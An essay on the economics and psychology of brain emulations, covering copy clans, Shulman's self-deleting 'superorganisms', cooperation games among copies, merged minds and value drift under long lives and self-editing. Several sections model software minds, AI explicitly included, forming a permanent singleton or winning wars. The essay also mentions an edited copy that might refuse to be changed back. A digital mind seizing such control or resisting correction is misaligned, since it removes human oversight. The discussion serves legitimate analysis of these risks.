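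Hanson notes that, because scanning destroys the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. This protects volunteers only until someone steals a copy, and in 1994 Hanson warned that pirates might torture millions of stolen copies into working. He later reviewed the history of slavery in *The Future of Slavery* and concluded that it gave no reason to expect all emulations to be slaves. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that the review was too quick and got some facts wrong.

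### Copies that want to live

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, worries more about copies that end without agreeing to it than about copies that agree. Selection should favour emulations that want to keep going, since those that don't will disappear. But emulations on a subsistence wage have almost no savings, and jobs sometimes pay less than expected, so an emulation that wants to live can still stop running because it can't pay its rent.

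Suppose an emulation has savings worth ten weeks' rent, and each week it is equally likely to gain or lose one week's rent. The chance that it runs out of money is about 32 per cent within 100 weeks and about 75 per cent within 1,000. If it asks for higher pay so that it can save more, a rival who doesn't will take the job. A clan could pool its members' risks, but Armstrong replies that the clans would then compete with each other on the same terms.

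Hanson answered that any competitive world contains a lot of death if we define death broadly enough, but that individuals needn't often feel terror as it approaches. An emulation with a recent backup might feel it had lost only a few days. Cheap storage would also help, since a bankrupt emulation could be paused for as long as someone paid to keep the file. But Armstrong's objection is that people who want to live don't get to, and that would be true even if they felt no terror. Selection might slowly weaken this objection, because a clan can flourish if its members want the clan to continue and care less about themselves. The first emulations, though, would be copies of humans, most of whom care a great deal about their own survival.

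### Whether such lives would be good

Hanson thinks the emulations he describes would have lives worth living, because productive people tend to be happier and emulations would avoid many of the miseries of the human poor. If biological humans continued to live about as well as before, emulations would add trillions of good lives. Armstrong would rather have better lives than more of them. He says he would accept a future containing nobody like himself if that avoided a world of poverty, little choice and constant death.

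Part of this disagreement is about how emulations would feel. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, warns against judging emulations' lives by how we would feel if we worked constantly and never saw our families again, since the emulations might be people who love their work. Selection makes this somewhat more likely, because a person who hated such a life would probably refuse to be copied into it. But a miserable emulation who agreed to be copied and worked well would multiply as fast as a happy one. Selection would favour happiness itself only if happy emulations did better work, which may be more true of inventors than of people who check forms.

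Alexander would object even if every emulation were happy. He grants that their world is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds, which count only how well lives go for those who live them. But the citizens of *Brave New World* are also comfortable and employed, and most readers find their society horrible. People value things besides contentment, and Alexander thinks they are entitled to defend those values even while admitting that they are local and arbitrary. Hanson replies that Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, is the sort of workaholic that employers would copy, and that it would be odd to find value only in his few hours of leisure. Hanson also asks readers to consider the emulations' own view of their world before rejecting it. This is a fair request, but the emulations' approval is weak evidence because employers would have picked people who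 approve.

### What laws could change

All of these predictions assume weak regulation, and Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does. Hanson accepts that strong worldwide limits on copying could keep wages up, but says they would need intrusive surveillance. If only some countries had such limits, the work would move to countries without them. In 1994 he argued for taxing emulations and sharing the proceeds with those who lost their jobs. He thought a ban would only delay the change and make it more sudden, since computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

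Surveillance may be easier than he suggests. Once hardware was cheap enough for Hanson's economy to begin, inspectors might have trouble finding a single emulation, but a few hidden copies wouldn't drive down everyone's wages. That would take billions of copies, and their power stations and cooling systems would be visible.

A limit on the size of clans would preserve some variety. If no clan could exceed 5 per cent of the population, the clan in the earlier example would reach its limit after about 34 rounds, and there would always be at least twenty clans. But they might still resemble one another if employers wanted the same qualities in all of them. A minimum wage would do more to protect what people enjoy. If the law required £60 an hour, the lawyer willing to work for £25 could no longer undercut the other. Employers would still copy whichever of them did the most work for £60. But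 after paying for its hardware, each copy would have £40 left to spend on things that earn nothing.

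## How copies of one person could act as one group

The members of a copy clan share a past, but each may still look after herself first. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would turn some clans into superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept their own deletion for the group's aims. He compares this to the evolution of many-celled animals and insect colonies, where the pressure to cooperate also depended on how much there was to gain. He thinks emulations would gain an extremely large amount.

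### What a group gains when its members accept deletion

Some of the gain would come from starting copies from a saved state at peak productivity and ending them after a short task, as with the copies Hanson calls spurs. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also break up longer jobs. A lawyer might study a case for two days, and the group would then save her state again and run a hundred copies from it, each drafting one part of the argument.

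That gain comes only once, but experiments could keep adding to it. A group could teach a million copies of one person in different ways, test them all, use the best as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest. Since the copies start identical, differences in their results come from the teaching or from luck, and using many copies averages out the luck. Suppose saved states triple a group's output once, while each round of experiments adds 1 per cent. After 111 rounds, the experiments would have tripled output too. Further rounds could add more, though the gains would presumably shrink as the group ran out of good ideas.

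The group could also alter the emulation's software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the search would be practical only for a group that could delete the failures and reuse their hardware. Some discoveries would work on anyone, but those that depended on the quirks of one person's brain would give a clan that experimented on itself a lead that its rivals couldn't copy.

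Deletion also keeps motives stable. Every copy of a saved state starts with the same loyalties, which the group can check through interviews, staged temptations and direct inspection of the software. Copies that keep running may change as they learn, as the bookkeeper's copy did when a faulty update rule gave it a taste for risk. If someone had replaced that copy every evening with the morning's version, the most it would pay for an even £100 bet would have risen by about 20p on an average day and then gone back to zero, never approaching £19.50. Unlike any test, replacement works even if nobody knows that the fault exists, but the copy never remembers the previous day.

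A group that can trust its members needs courts less. If a company developed a much better emulated engineer, pirates would have a huge incentive to steal her, because labour is a far larger part of most firms' costs than any software is today. Even without pirates, her own copies could multiply until their wages barely covered their hardware, leaving no profit to pay for developing her. In a superorganism, the copies would limit their numbers because they shared the group's aims, so the group could keep charging a high price.

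### Who would agree to be deleted

Some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memories and intentions that carry over, rather than strict identity. He discussed a "teletransporter" that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies.

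Shulman acknowledges that an emulation facing deletion is in a somewhat different position. The survivor is a sibling copied from the same earlier state, who will never remember the deleted copy's afternoon. But someone who thinks psychological similarity is what matters would agree with Hanson that only the afternoon is lost.

Others might believe that deletion is death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her plans and commitments. Oesterheld thinks selection could lead emulations to see the clan as what matters morally, much as some conservationists protect a species at the expense of individual animals. He expects they would still want at least one copy to survive.

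Even a selfish founder has a reason to produce loyal copies. Suppose she cares only about her future selves and is about to become two people, B and C, whom she cares about equally. If each looks after only herself, they may fight over hardware, and the founder would regret the loss to either. She would therefore prefer B and C to care about each other as much as about themselves, and she might use the group's educational experiments to make sure they did.

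These attitudes could be rare at first and still spread, since a modest advantage in productivity is enough when wages barely cover the cost of hardware. Laws could prevent this within one country, but Shulman expects countries with such laws to fall behind any country without them. The countries that fell behind might then repeal their laws, or a stronger neighbour might impose its own values on them by force.

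### A war that only one side could bear

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but the retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants are separate individuals, each faces a 90 per cent chance of death, so winning would still be a disaster for them. For a superorganism, the losses would be no worse than the deletions it makes on an ordinary day. The survivors would build new hardware, partly from what they had captured, and fill it with copies. Growing back from a tenth of the population takes about 3.3 doublings, so at the monthly doubling Hanson expects for the emulation economy, the attacker would recover its numbers in a little over three months.

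The contrast is less sharp if self-concerned emulations keep backups in a safe place. But after the war they would have hardware to run only a tenth of themselves, and each would care a lot about who came back first, whereas members of a superorganism wouldn't mind which of them were running. The threat of casualties alone wouldn't deter a superorganism, but an enemy could still deter it by threatening something it valued, such as its saved states or the project its members were working for.

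### From a copy clan to a singleton

The same supply of trusted copies would help a superorganism govern. Shulman describes an army, a civil service and a police force staffed by billions of copies of a few saved states. Fresh copies would replace the old ones after a short period of work, so their politics would never shift. There could be one such official for every other resident. This government could ban dangerous weapons, enforce limits on copying or protect a liberal constitution. It could also be a tyranny whose officers never turned against it, which might make it permanent.

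Superorganisms that distrusted each other might also combine. Suppose two countries want to ban a weapon, but neither will admit the other's inspectors because they might be spies. Shulman proposes joint teams containing copies from both ruling lineages. The members would study the same sensor feeds, and any of them could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The team would regularly return to its saved state, forgetting any military secrets it had seen. Each country could then let the inspectors go anywhere, and if more countries joined, the arrangement could grow into a singleton without one lineage conquering the rest.

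Shulman concludes that superorganisms, by making a singleton easier to form, would raise the risk that a single set of objectionable values takes over the world for good. For the same reason, they would lower the risk that unlimited competition removes happiness, humour and consciousness, the outcome Bostrom described in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Under such competition, a group that refused a risky change to its software could lose its hardware to a group that accepted it, even if the change sometimes caused insanity or altered people's values. The competition could continue in space, where the fastest colonisers might use almost everything they found to go faster. Shulman thinks emulations would probably try to form a singleton to prevent this, provided they could do so before they spread through space.

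He doesn't estimate which effect is larger, and the answer depends partly on timing. Competition might give the population inhuman values before the singleton forms, and the singleton would then preserve them. He therefore recommends selecting, testing and bringing up the earliest emulations very carefully, so that any later superorganisms start from benevolent people. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom adds that trying to create a singleton by force is dangerous while other powers remain strong. He also suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, which would be harder if copies of a few people held every office.

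The same argument applies to software minds of any kind, not only those that come from brains. Shulman made this general argument in a January 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a related idea, in which an AI enforces a constitution. The AI's creators store copies of it in several places and can reload the original later as a check. If they used the saved copy to judge the working version rather than replace it, the working version could keep learning.

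### Hanson's reply

Hanson's best point in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), is that emulations could get most of these benefits from property rights, contracts and trade. Farmers have long accepted that they would starve if their land produced too little, without belonging to a superorganism. An emulation could agree before copying that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its expenses. Finding people who would accept those terms peacefully takes much less selection than finding people devoted to a group. Clans would need property rights against each other anyway, so applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

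This removes much of Shulman's economic case. A hospital that wants a rested surgeon for an hour needs only one who will sign a contract, and whoever controls the hardware can enforce it. Contracts work less well for the software experiments, because nobody can tell a volunteer in advance what an untested alteration will do to her.

Hanson also doubts that it is practical for large groups to keep their values aligned. He observes that successful systems in nature and in human organisations share values strongly on small scales and weakly on large ones. For example, a firm is more united than a nation, and a brain more than a species. He thinks Shulman pictures values as a small file that any number of minds can load, when they may be closely connected to everything else in a mind and change as each part adapts to its own work.

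That worry is reasonable for minds that develop separately, but it applies less to copies restored from a saved state. Restoring a saved state copies the whole mind, so nobody has to separate its values from the rest. The history of nations is a poor guide to how such copies would act as a group, because no nation has been able to staff its army with copies of one well-tested soldier.

Copying the whole mind has a different drawback, which Hanson identifies as lost innovation. Copies that work at different jobs get better at those jobs, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

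Even a guard would face this problem. Suppose each guard works an eight-hour shift and needs an hour's briefing for every week since the group saved the guard's state. After eight weeks the briefing would fill the whole shift, so the group would have to save a newly briefed guard and start again from that state. Over a year this line of guards would accumulate about 52 hours of new experience, compared with 2,920 hours for a guard who worked every day without replacement. The figures are invented, but they suggest that replacement would greatly slow changes in values without stopping them. The group could also test each new state before using it. Replacement would do much more harm to work that must produce new ideas, such as research.

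Hanson adds that evolution has already adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, perhaps mental agility. If he is right, free clans with good contracts might outcompete superorganisms. Neither he nor Shulman has evidence that could settle which kind of group would win.

Hanson's reply is weakest on war and government. Contracts need someone to enforce them, and shared motives are most valuable where no court exists. A clan that could rely on its own copies would also be well placed to take over the courts. Hanson allows that emulation organisations might be somewhat larger than ours, but sees no reason for them to cover a whole civilisation. This is a good argument against the idea that one lineage's values would spread everywhere through ordinary growth and cooperation. It doesn't rule out conquest, and it hardly applies to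 Shulman's treaty, whose members keep different values and watch each other. The treaty has practical weaknesses, because every party would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspectors' software or hardware.

### Twenty copies of one selfish person

A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that shared values aren't enough for cooperation. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, the copies will still compete even though they agree.

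An experimenter makes 19 copies of a woman and puts all 20 in separate rooms with £10 each. Each can keep her money, or give it up so that each of the other 19 gets £1. Each cares only about her own balance. If k of the others give, she ends with 10 + k pounds if she keeps her money and k pounds if she gives it up.

| Others who give | If she keeps | If she gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10 | £0 |
| 10 | £20 | £10 |
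| 19 | £29 | £19 |

Keeping the money is £10 better in every row. But if all 20 keep it, each has £10, and if all 20 give it, each has £19.

The game is a variation on one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried on friends and colleagues. Oesterheld explains in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* why copies might play it differently from strangers. If the copies are exact, run without randomness and see identical rooms, they will all make the same choice. Each will get £19 if they all give and £10 if none do, so she should give.

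She can't improve on this by deciding that everyone except her should give. The other copies have the same reason to make an exception for themselves, so they would all keep their money.

The copies don't have to be exact. Let p be the chance that another copy gives if she gives, and q the chance that another copy gives if she keeps. She expects 19p pounds from giving and 10 + 19q from keeping, so giving is better when

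p − q > 10/19 ≈ 0.53

p − q is 1 for exact copies and usually close to 0 for strangers, because one stranger's choice is very weak evidence about another's. A copy who had forgotten a childhood holiday or read the instructions in a different typeface would almost certainly still reason the same way.

Many philosophers reject this argument. According to causal decision theory, people should consider only what their choices bring about. Her choice has no effect on what happens in the other rooms, so on this theory she should keep the £10. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice indicates about the rest of the world, so it recommends giving.

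The theories agree if she commits herself before she is copied. There is only one of her then, and a firm commitment to give will cause all 20 copies to give, so even a causal reasoner should make it. The commitment has to be binding because a causal reasoner who could reconsider in her room would keep the money.

Cooperation based on similar reasoning can break down as the copies diverge. Suppose they all start out thinking alike and are equally likely to reach either answer, and each day 1 per cent of those who still think alike start to decide at random. After d days, the chance that any two copies both still think alike is 0.99^(2d), which is also the value of p − q. This falls below 10/19 on the 32nd day, when about 27 per cent of the copies are deciding at random. From then on, a copy who can't tell whether she is one of them should keep her money. If giving cost £5 instead of £10,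 cooperation would last until the 67th day.

Learning what the others chose can end cooperation much faster. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' replies and tells each player, very reliably, what the others have chosen. A player's own choice then reveals almost nothing new about the others' choices, so unless she has committed herself beforehand, she does better by keeping, even if she hears that everyone else gave. The players would all be better off without the postal worker.

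Oesterheld expects emulations to take this kind of reasoning more seriously than humans do, since they would often deal with recent copies of themselves. He also thinks the reasoning may not matter much in practice. The 20 women could get the same £19 each by signing an enforceable contract before going into their rooms.

A member of a superorganism will give without the contract or the theory. If she values £1 for any copy as much as £1 for herself, she will give because it costs the group £10 and brings it £19. She will do so even if she knows that the other 19 won't, and even if their lives have been very different since the copying.

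### Joining minds together

Copies might go further and become one mind. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) note that 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Cutting those fibres produces two minds in one head, each with its own knowledge, preferences and focus of attention. Sotala and Valpola suggest that connecting two brains in a similar way would merge their minds into one. This would probably take millions of connections, whereas one of the implants they describe had 96 electrodes. Engineers could connect emulations in software, but they would still have to know which neurons to connect.

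A direct link between brains would probably leave the combined mind with only one focus of attention, so two workers would become one. If someone later cut the link, each might lose access to what the other knew. Sotala and Valpola prefer to give each person an "exocortex", an artificial extension that works like another region of the brain's outer layer, and to connect these extensions. The members could then share memories while each went on thinking separately. The system would build the shared memory by combining the changes that each person's thinking made to the connections. Sotala and Valpola cite evidence that a brain can learn to use unfamiliar inputs: mice born with an added gene for a light-sensitive pigment developed colour vision like a primate's.

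If this worked, it would answer Hanson's point about lost innovation, since specialists could pool their skills without years of teaching. Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist joined to a physicist, who might notice a link between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Copies of one person should be easier to combine than strangers, because engineers could compare each copy with the same original and add up the changes. But two copies may have altered the same neural connection to store different lessons, and adding those changes together might preserve neither lesson. These conflicts would be more common the longer the copies had lived apart.

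Merging minds could also create trust. In a large group, a member with other goals is tempted to do less than her share and rely on the others. Sotala and Valpola argue that merged minds could show each other that they were fully committed to the common goal, and would know what the others were doing. Twenty copies that merged into one mind would have one bank balance, so they would no longer have to choose between keeping money and giving it to each other.

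A mind formed from recent copies of one bookkeeper would probably still have values close to hers. A mind formed from copies of a bookkeeper, a soldier and a physicist might want things that none of them had wanted, and testers would have no single original person to compare it with.

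## How emulations could change after they start running

Even an emulation that begins as a faithful copy of someone, with no faults in its update rules to gradually change it, could come to want different things, as people do in an ordinary life. It might also live far longer than anyone has, in circumstances no human has known, and it could edit its own mind.

### A thousand years of small changes

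Psychologists measure how stable a trait is by scoring a group of people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone has kept their place relative to the others, while 0 means the first score is useless for predicting the second.

Imagine testing a thousand emulated people for generosity once every subjective year, meaning a year as they experience it. Let v(t) be one emulation's score in year t, measured from the group's average. A simple model of drift is

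v(t+1) = 0.999 v(t) + e(t)

where e(t) is a random nudge, unrelated to anything that happened before, and just large enough to keep the group as varied as it was. Scores one year apart then correlate 0.999. If nothing pulls the emulations back towards their own starting points, the correlation after n years is 0.999^n, which is about 0.37 after 1,000 years. By then the original scores account for only about 14 per cent of the variation between the emulations.

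At five times human speed, 1,000 subjective years take 200 calendar years. At a thousand times human speed they take one.

The model leaves out any change that all the emulations share. If every emulation became more selfish by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would still be 1.

### How stable people are

The figure of 0.999 is only an illustration, and living people seem to be less stable than that. In 1984 the psychologist James Conley estimated that traits such as extraversion correlate about 0.98 from one year to the next, after correcting for errors in the tests. Ulrich Schimmack checked this estimate in *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (Replication Index, 2019), using an American study that questioned people three times over 20 years. For the five main personality traits, the first and last scores correlated between 0.72 and 0.85.

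Correlations between personality tests taken years apart fall short of 1 partly because people make errors in answering the questionnaires. These errors lower a correlation by the same amount whether the gap is one year or twenty, while real change builds up. Neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed, correlated 0.78 over the first decade and 0.80 over the second. If the shortfall had all been real change, the correlation over both decades would have been about 0.62 (0.78 × 0.80), but it was 0.72. After correcting for such errors, Schimmack estimated 20-year correlations of 0.83 to 0.92, equivalent to a little over 0.99 a year.

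There is less evidence on how stable people's values are than on how stable their personalities are. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. In seven surveys, the participants rated how much they cared about things like security, power and helping others. On average, their ratings correlated 0.53 between consecutive surveys and 0.44 between the first and the last. If lasting change had caused the whole drop from 1 to 0.53, the correlation after six intervals would have been about 0.02. So most of the drop must have been measurement error or passing mood, and a rough fit to the two figures suggests that the lasting part of people's values correlates about 0.98 from one year to the next.

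These rates make a large difference over a long life:

| Subjective years | 0.999 a year | 0.99 a year | 0.98 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the correlation from one year to the next is 0.99, it falls to 0.37 after 100 years instead of 1,000. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would reach 0.37 in about five weeks.

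### Whether the drift stops

The table assumes that drift accumulates indefinitely, but it may level off. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, drew two curves through a set of adult personality correlations that averaged about 0.65. One curve fell towards zero as the gap between tests grew, and the other levelled off at about 0.55. Both fitted the data, but they imply very different amounts of personality change over a long life.

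To test whether the correlation between earlier and later personality levels off over time, researchers gathered 3,218 correlations from 124 samples, covering 50,207 people. Neuroticism at age one only weakly predicted later neuroticism, but the correlation levelled off at around 0.2 to 0.3, though there were few data on people over 30. The researchers explain this by influences on a person that never change, such as genes. A stable family or workplace can have a similar effect. People also choose surroundings that suit them, and a warm person gets friendly reactions that keep her warm.

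An estimate in Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019) puts the permanent part at about 70 per cent of the reliable differences in personality. If the other 30 per cent drifted at 0.98 a year, the correlation after n years would be

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.98^n

This is 0.74 after 100 years and never falls below 0.7. But in the American data, all five traits correlated less over 20 years than over either decade alone, which suggests that the permanent part is smaller, or that levelling off takes longer than some models assume.

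Researchers also disagree about whether people's attitudes change lastingly. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed more than 500 survey questions and found that most people's answers fluctuate around a fixed baseline. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) criticises such research for relying on short studies. Using six long-running ones, it finds that attitudes and values can still change after the early years.

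Some changes also move people in the same direction, which correlations can't detect. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used German surveys covering 18 and 26 years and found that, up to about the age of 40, people came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and status. *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time*, from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, describes a study in which three-quarters of the participants kept their outlook for decades, and four-fifths of those who changed became more conservative. A population of emulations might also change in the same direction, and comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

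The longest study found the least stability in personality. Scottish teachers rated 1,208 pupils at about age 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance and self-confidence. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers traced the survivors, 174 of whom agreed to rate themselves and be rated by someone close to them. None of the six characteristics showed a reliable positive correlation over the 63 years. A more elaborate analysis with stronger assumptions found modest stability in moods and possibly in conscientiousness.

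This result probably exaggerates how much an adult would change. Teenagers change quickly, and a teacher and a pensioner may mean different things by "perseverance". Even at 77, the participants' self-ratings correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings from people who knew them well. An earlier study that Harris and colleagues describe is a better guide for an emulation of a middle-aged person. In that study, 99 men took the same personality test 30 years apart, the second time at an average age of 77. Their scores correlated between 0.28 and 0.74, depending on the scale.

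No study can follow anyone for longer than a human life, so nobody knows whether a correlation that holds steady for 50 years would hold for 1,000. That depends on what keeps it steady. In an emulation, the fixed parts of the software, such as the update rules and the simulated hormones, would do much of what genes do in a living person. They would keep pulling the emulated person back towards her old self unless someone altered them. Her surroundings would be much more likely to change.

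### Minds that grow rigid

Hanson doubts that many emulations would work for anywhere near 1,000 subjective years. In *The Age of Em* he argues that minds become less flexible with experience, even if the brain doesn't decay. He compares them to large, old software programs, which programmers patch repeatedly to suit new needs until starting afresh is cheaper than making further changes. An old emulation would similarly be excellent at what it already knew but poor at learning anything new. Employers would retire it and train a younger copy, and many retired emulations would run more slowly to save money.

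If he is right, drift would matter less. An old mind that can barely learn may also barely change its values. If employers retired every emulation after a subjective century, no working emulation would have drifted for longer than that. A retired emulation running at a slow speed would also live through fewer subjective years in each calendar year.

The human evidence supports only part of this. Among the Dutch participants, average ratings changed mainly in the youngest generation, where six of the nine values shifted, and not at all in the oldest. But people's rankings relative to others in their generation changed slightly more in the oldest generation than among the baby boomers. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), which combined studies of 178,503 people, found that personality becomes more stable until early adulthood, with little sign of a further increase after 25. Some studies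 suggest that stability falls again in old age, but Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues note in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (2022) that others haven't found this.

It is unclear why old people find it harder to learn. If the cause is ageing tissue, an emulation could avoid it and stay as open to change at 500 as at 30. If the cause is how much the brain has already stored, as Hanson thinks, an emulation would become less open to change as it aged, however well its software ran.

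Too little change could also be a problem. An emulation keeps its property when it retires, so a retired founder who owned most of her clan's hardware could still decide what the clan did, perhaps based on opinions she had formed in a world that no longer existed.

### Living fast, apart and in charge

Fast emulations would lose close contact with slower people even if they wanted to keep it. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed who called her brother every week would wait about 19 subjective years between calls. If he took five seconds to answer a question, she would experience the pause as 83 minutes. At five times human speed, the calls would feel five weeks apart, a gap that many families manage.

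A fast emulation could have thousands of companions at her own speed, so she wouldn't be lonely. But she would lose the people who remembered what she used to be like and might tell her that she had changed. Fraley and Roberts describe how other people's expectations help to keep a personality stable. Her new companions' expectations, formed by life at high speed, might reinforce a different personality.

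Emigration may be the closest human comparison to becoming an emulation. Psychologists have looked for changes in people's values after emigration, as they have after earthquakes, terrorist attacks and becoming a parent. An emulation would move to a world where nobody has a body, a friend may be a copy of oneself, and some people live only for an afternoon. Unlike emigrants, it might not be able to visit home and find it recognisable.

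An emulation could also become more stable, or more extreme, because she could choose her virtual surroundings so completely. Smallenbroek and colleagues mention a study of English police trainees which suggested that training that encourages a value is most likely to strengthen it in people who already prize it. An emulation who admired discipline might spend 50 subjective years among others who admired it, without meeting anyone who found it excessive.

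Power is harder to study, since nobody can assign unchecked power at random and compare the results. Many rulers became crueller in office, but cruel people may also be better at reaching office. Rulers also usually experience fear, war and flattery, so it is difficult to tell what made them crueller.

Maximilien Robespierre is a suggestive case. In 1791 he urged France to abolish the death penalty. In December 1792 he said he still hated it, but that the king had to die so that the country could live. By 1794 he was one of the leaders of the Terror, in which the courts had about 17,000 people executed. He didn't think he had abandoned his principles. Each new danger seemed to him to justify another exception. But there have also been rulers like George Washington, who twice gave up power he could probably have kept.

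An emulation who governed slower people would face fewer checks on her power than a human ruler. If she ran a thousand times faster than her subjects, a crowd that took a day to gather outside her office would give her almost three subjective years to prepare. She would hear most objections long after she had made up her mind, and she might come to see her subjects more as slow-moving objects than as people. Copies of her in other offices would face the same temptations, so they might all change in the same way and agree that nothing was wrong.

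### Improving a brain that nobody designed

An emulation could also change because someone edits it. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it and so produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers notes that human reproduction isn't, because having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children.

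Emulating a brain doesn't obviously give engineers a way to make it more intelligent. Once a copy is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it cleverer. Running it faster doesn't either, since Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence. Engineers would have to alter the emulated brain itself, which they would have copied without fully understanding it. Its abilities aren't located in separate parts, just as no single transistor in the Atari chip contains the game Donkey Kong. Changing one chemical signal may therefore affect memory, mood and concern for strangers together.

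Engineers would probably begin with changes that have a human precedent. They could imitate the effects of a stimulant without the strain on the heart, keep an emulation as alert as she is after a good night's sleep, or connect her to a searchable record of everything she has read. Adding neurons would be more ambitious. Mice given an extra pigment for colour vision learned to use it, which suggests that a brain can sometimes exploit a new part, but this is weak evidence that extra neurons would help an emulation understand more mathematics.

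An emulation's intelligence might soon stop growing. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10 per cent gain leads to a further gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, so that the total never exceeds about 21 per cent. Changes in values have no such limit, so an emulation that could not become any cleverer could still change what she cared about, sometimes as a side effect of edits meant to do something else. For instance, an emulation edited so that she never got bored would spend her life differently, and might lose patience with people who did get bored.

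Engineers could test each edit to an emulation on a copy first, as in the experiments Shulman describes. But someone would have to decide whether the edit had gone badly, and the edited copy may like her new self and refuse to be changed back.

### Changes that each seem acceptable

Suppose an emulated bookkeeper gives £1,000 a month to famine relief. Someone offers her an edit that would improve her concentration but weaken her sympathy for strangers by 5 per cent, so that she would give £950. She accepts after careful thought. The edited version gets the same offer, compares it with what she gives now, and accepts too. After 14 such edits she gives about £490, and after 45 she gives less than £100. The original bookkeeper would have refused immediately if offered all 45 edits together.

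Each version of the woman in this story judges the next edit by her own standards, which the previous edit has changed. The first version approves of the second and the second approves of the third, but the first wouldn't necessarily approve of the third, let alone the forty-sixth. This is true even though nobody is tricked or makes a mistake in arithmetic.

The emulation could protect herself by saving her original version and letting it veto any edit. If the original would accept a total loss of 10 per cent, the process stops at about £900, after two edits. But she might then never become anything the original couldn't appreciate. She could also edit her mind so that her values could not change, but this would make her present mistakes permanent too.

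The essay *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* is pessimistic about such changes. (Wireheaders stimulate their own pleasure directly, and a paperclipper is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips.) Its author sees identity as a matter of degree, so that a person who changes a lot has partly died. For fear of such "small deaths", the author avoids drugs with long-term effects on the mind, and would consider becoming a contented Iowa farmer almost as bad as dying. The author also fears that some changes would be irreversible, and that competition would push altered humans towards goals nobody now cares about.

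A commenter replied by imagining that our species had never had humour, love or friendship, and that someone then invented one of them. Many people would see no value in it, and the commenter thinks they would be wrong. If so, an unedited person's rejection of her edited successor doesn't show that the successor is worse off. The author answered that a world without humour would be acceptable, and that nobody could prove its inhabitants wrong. Their underlying disagreement was about whether values can be mistaken at all. For anyone who thinks they can't, the original bookkeeper's objection and her last version's approval both carry weight, because each reflects the values she holds at the time.

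Another, simpler reply is that people also change this way as they grow up. If a series of small, approved changes were enough to make the result bad, nearly every adult would be a bad result. A boy of eight who thinks kissing is disgusting and wants to spend all his money on sweets would be appalled by the man he becomes at 40, yet he gets there by small steps and is mostly content with each one. The pensioners in the Scottish study bore little measurable resemblance to the teenagers their teachers had described, and hardly anyone would call that a disaster.

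The reply shows that such a chain is not always bad, but it is less reassuring about where a chain of edits might lead. Billions of people have grown up before the boy of eight, so his parents have a fair idea of what he will be like at 40 and can tell him that he will probably be glad to have grown up. His genes and his body limit how far he can change, and his own children will start again from roughly where he did. The bookkeeper's edits could remove those limits one at a time, and she would have no earlier case from which to predict what the forty-sixth version would be like.

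## Where emulations and engineered AI get their values

An emulation starts with values that a person acquired by living, however much it changes later. An engineered AI starts as a network of random numbers and gets any aims it has from training.

### From a childhood to a scan

The emulated bookkeeper's caution came partly from her genes, which nobody chose, and partly from her parents, teachers and friends, none of whom fully controlled the result. Her values are mostly formed by the time engineers scan her brain, so the main choice left is whom to copy. In Hanson's economy, employers and lenders would choose the people who earned them the most, but a government might choose for loyalty, and a laboratory might have to take whoever volunteered. The first volunteers for a fatal scan might mostly be people who were dying or unusually keen on the technology.

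If the makers of an emulation choose the wrong person to scan, there may be evidence of it beforehand. A founder's colleagues know whether she took credit for their work, and her children know whether she kept her promises. Forty years of behaviour are better evidence than any interview, although they reveal little about how she would treat people who couldn't resist her.

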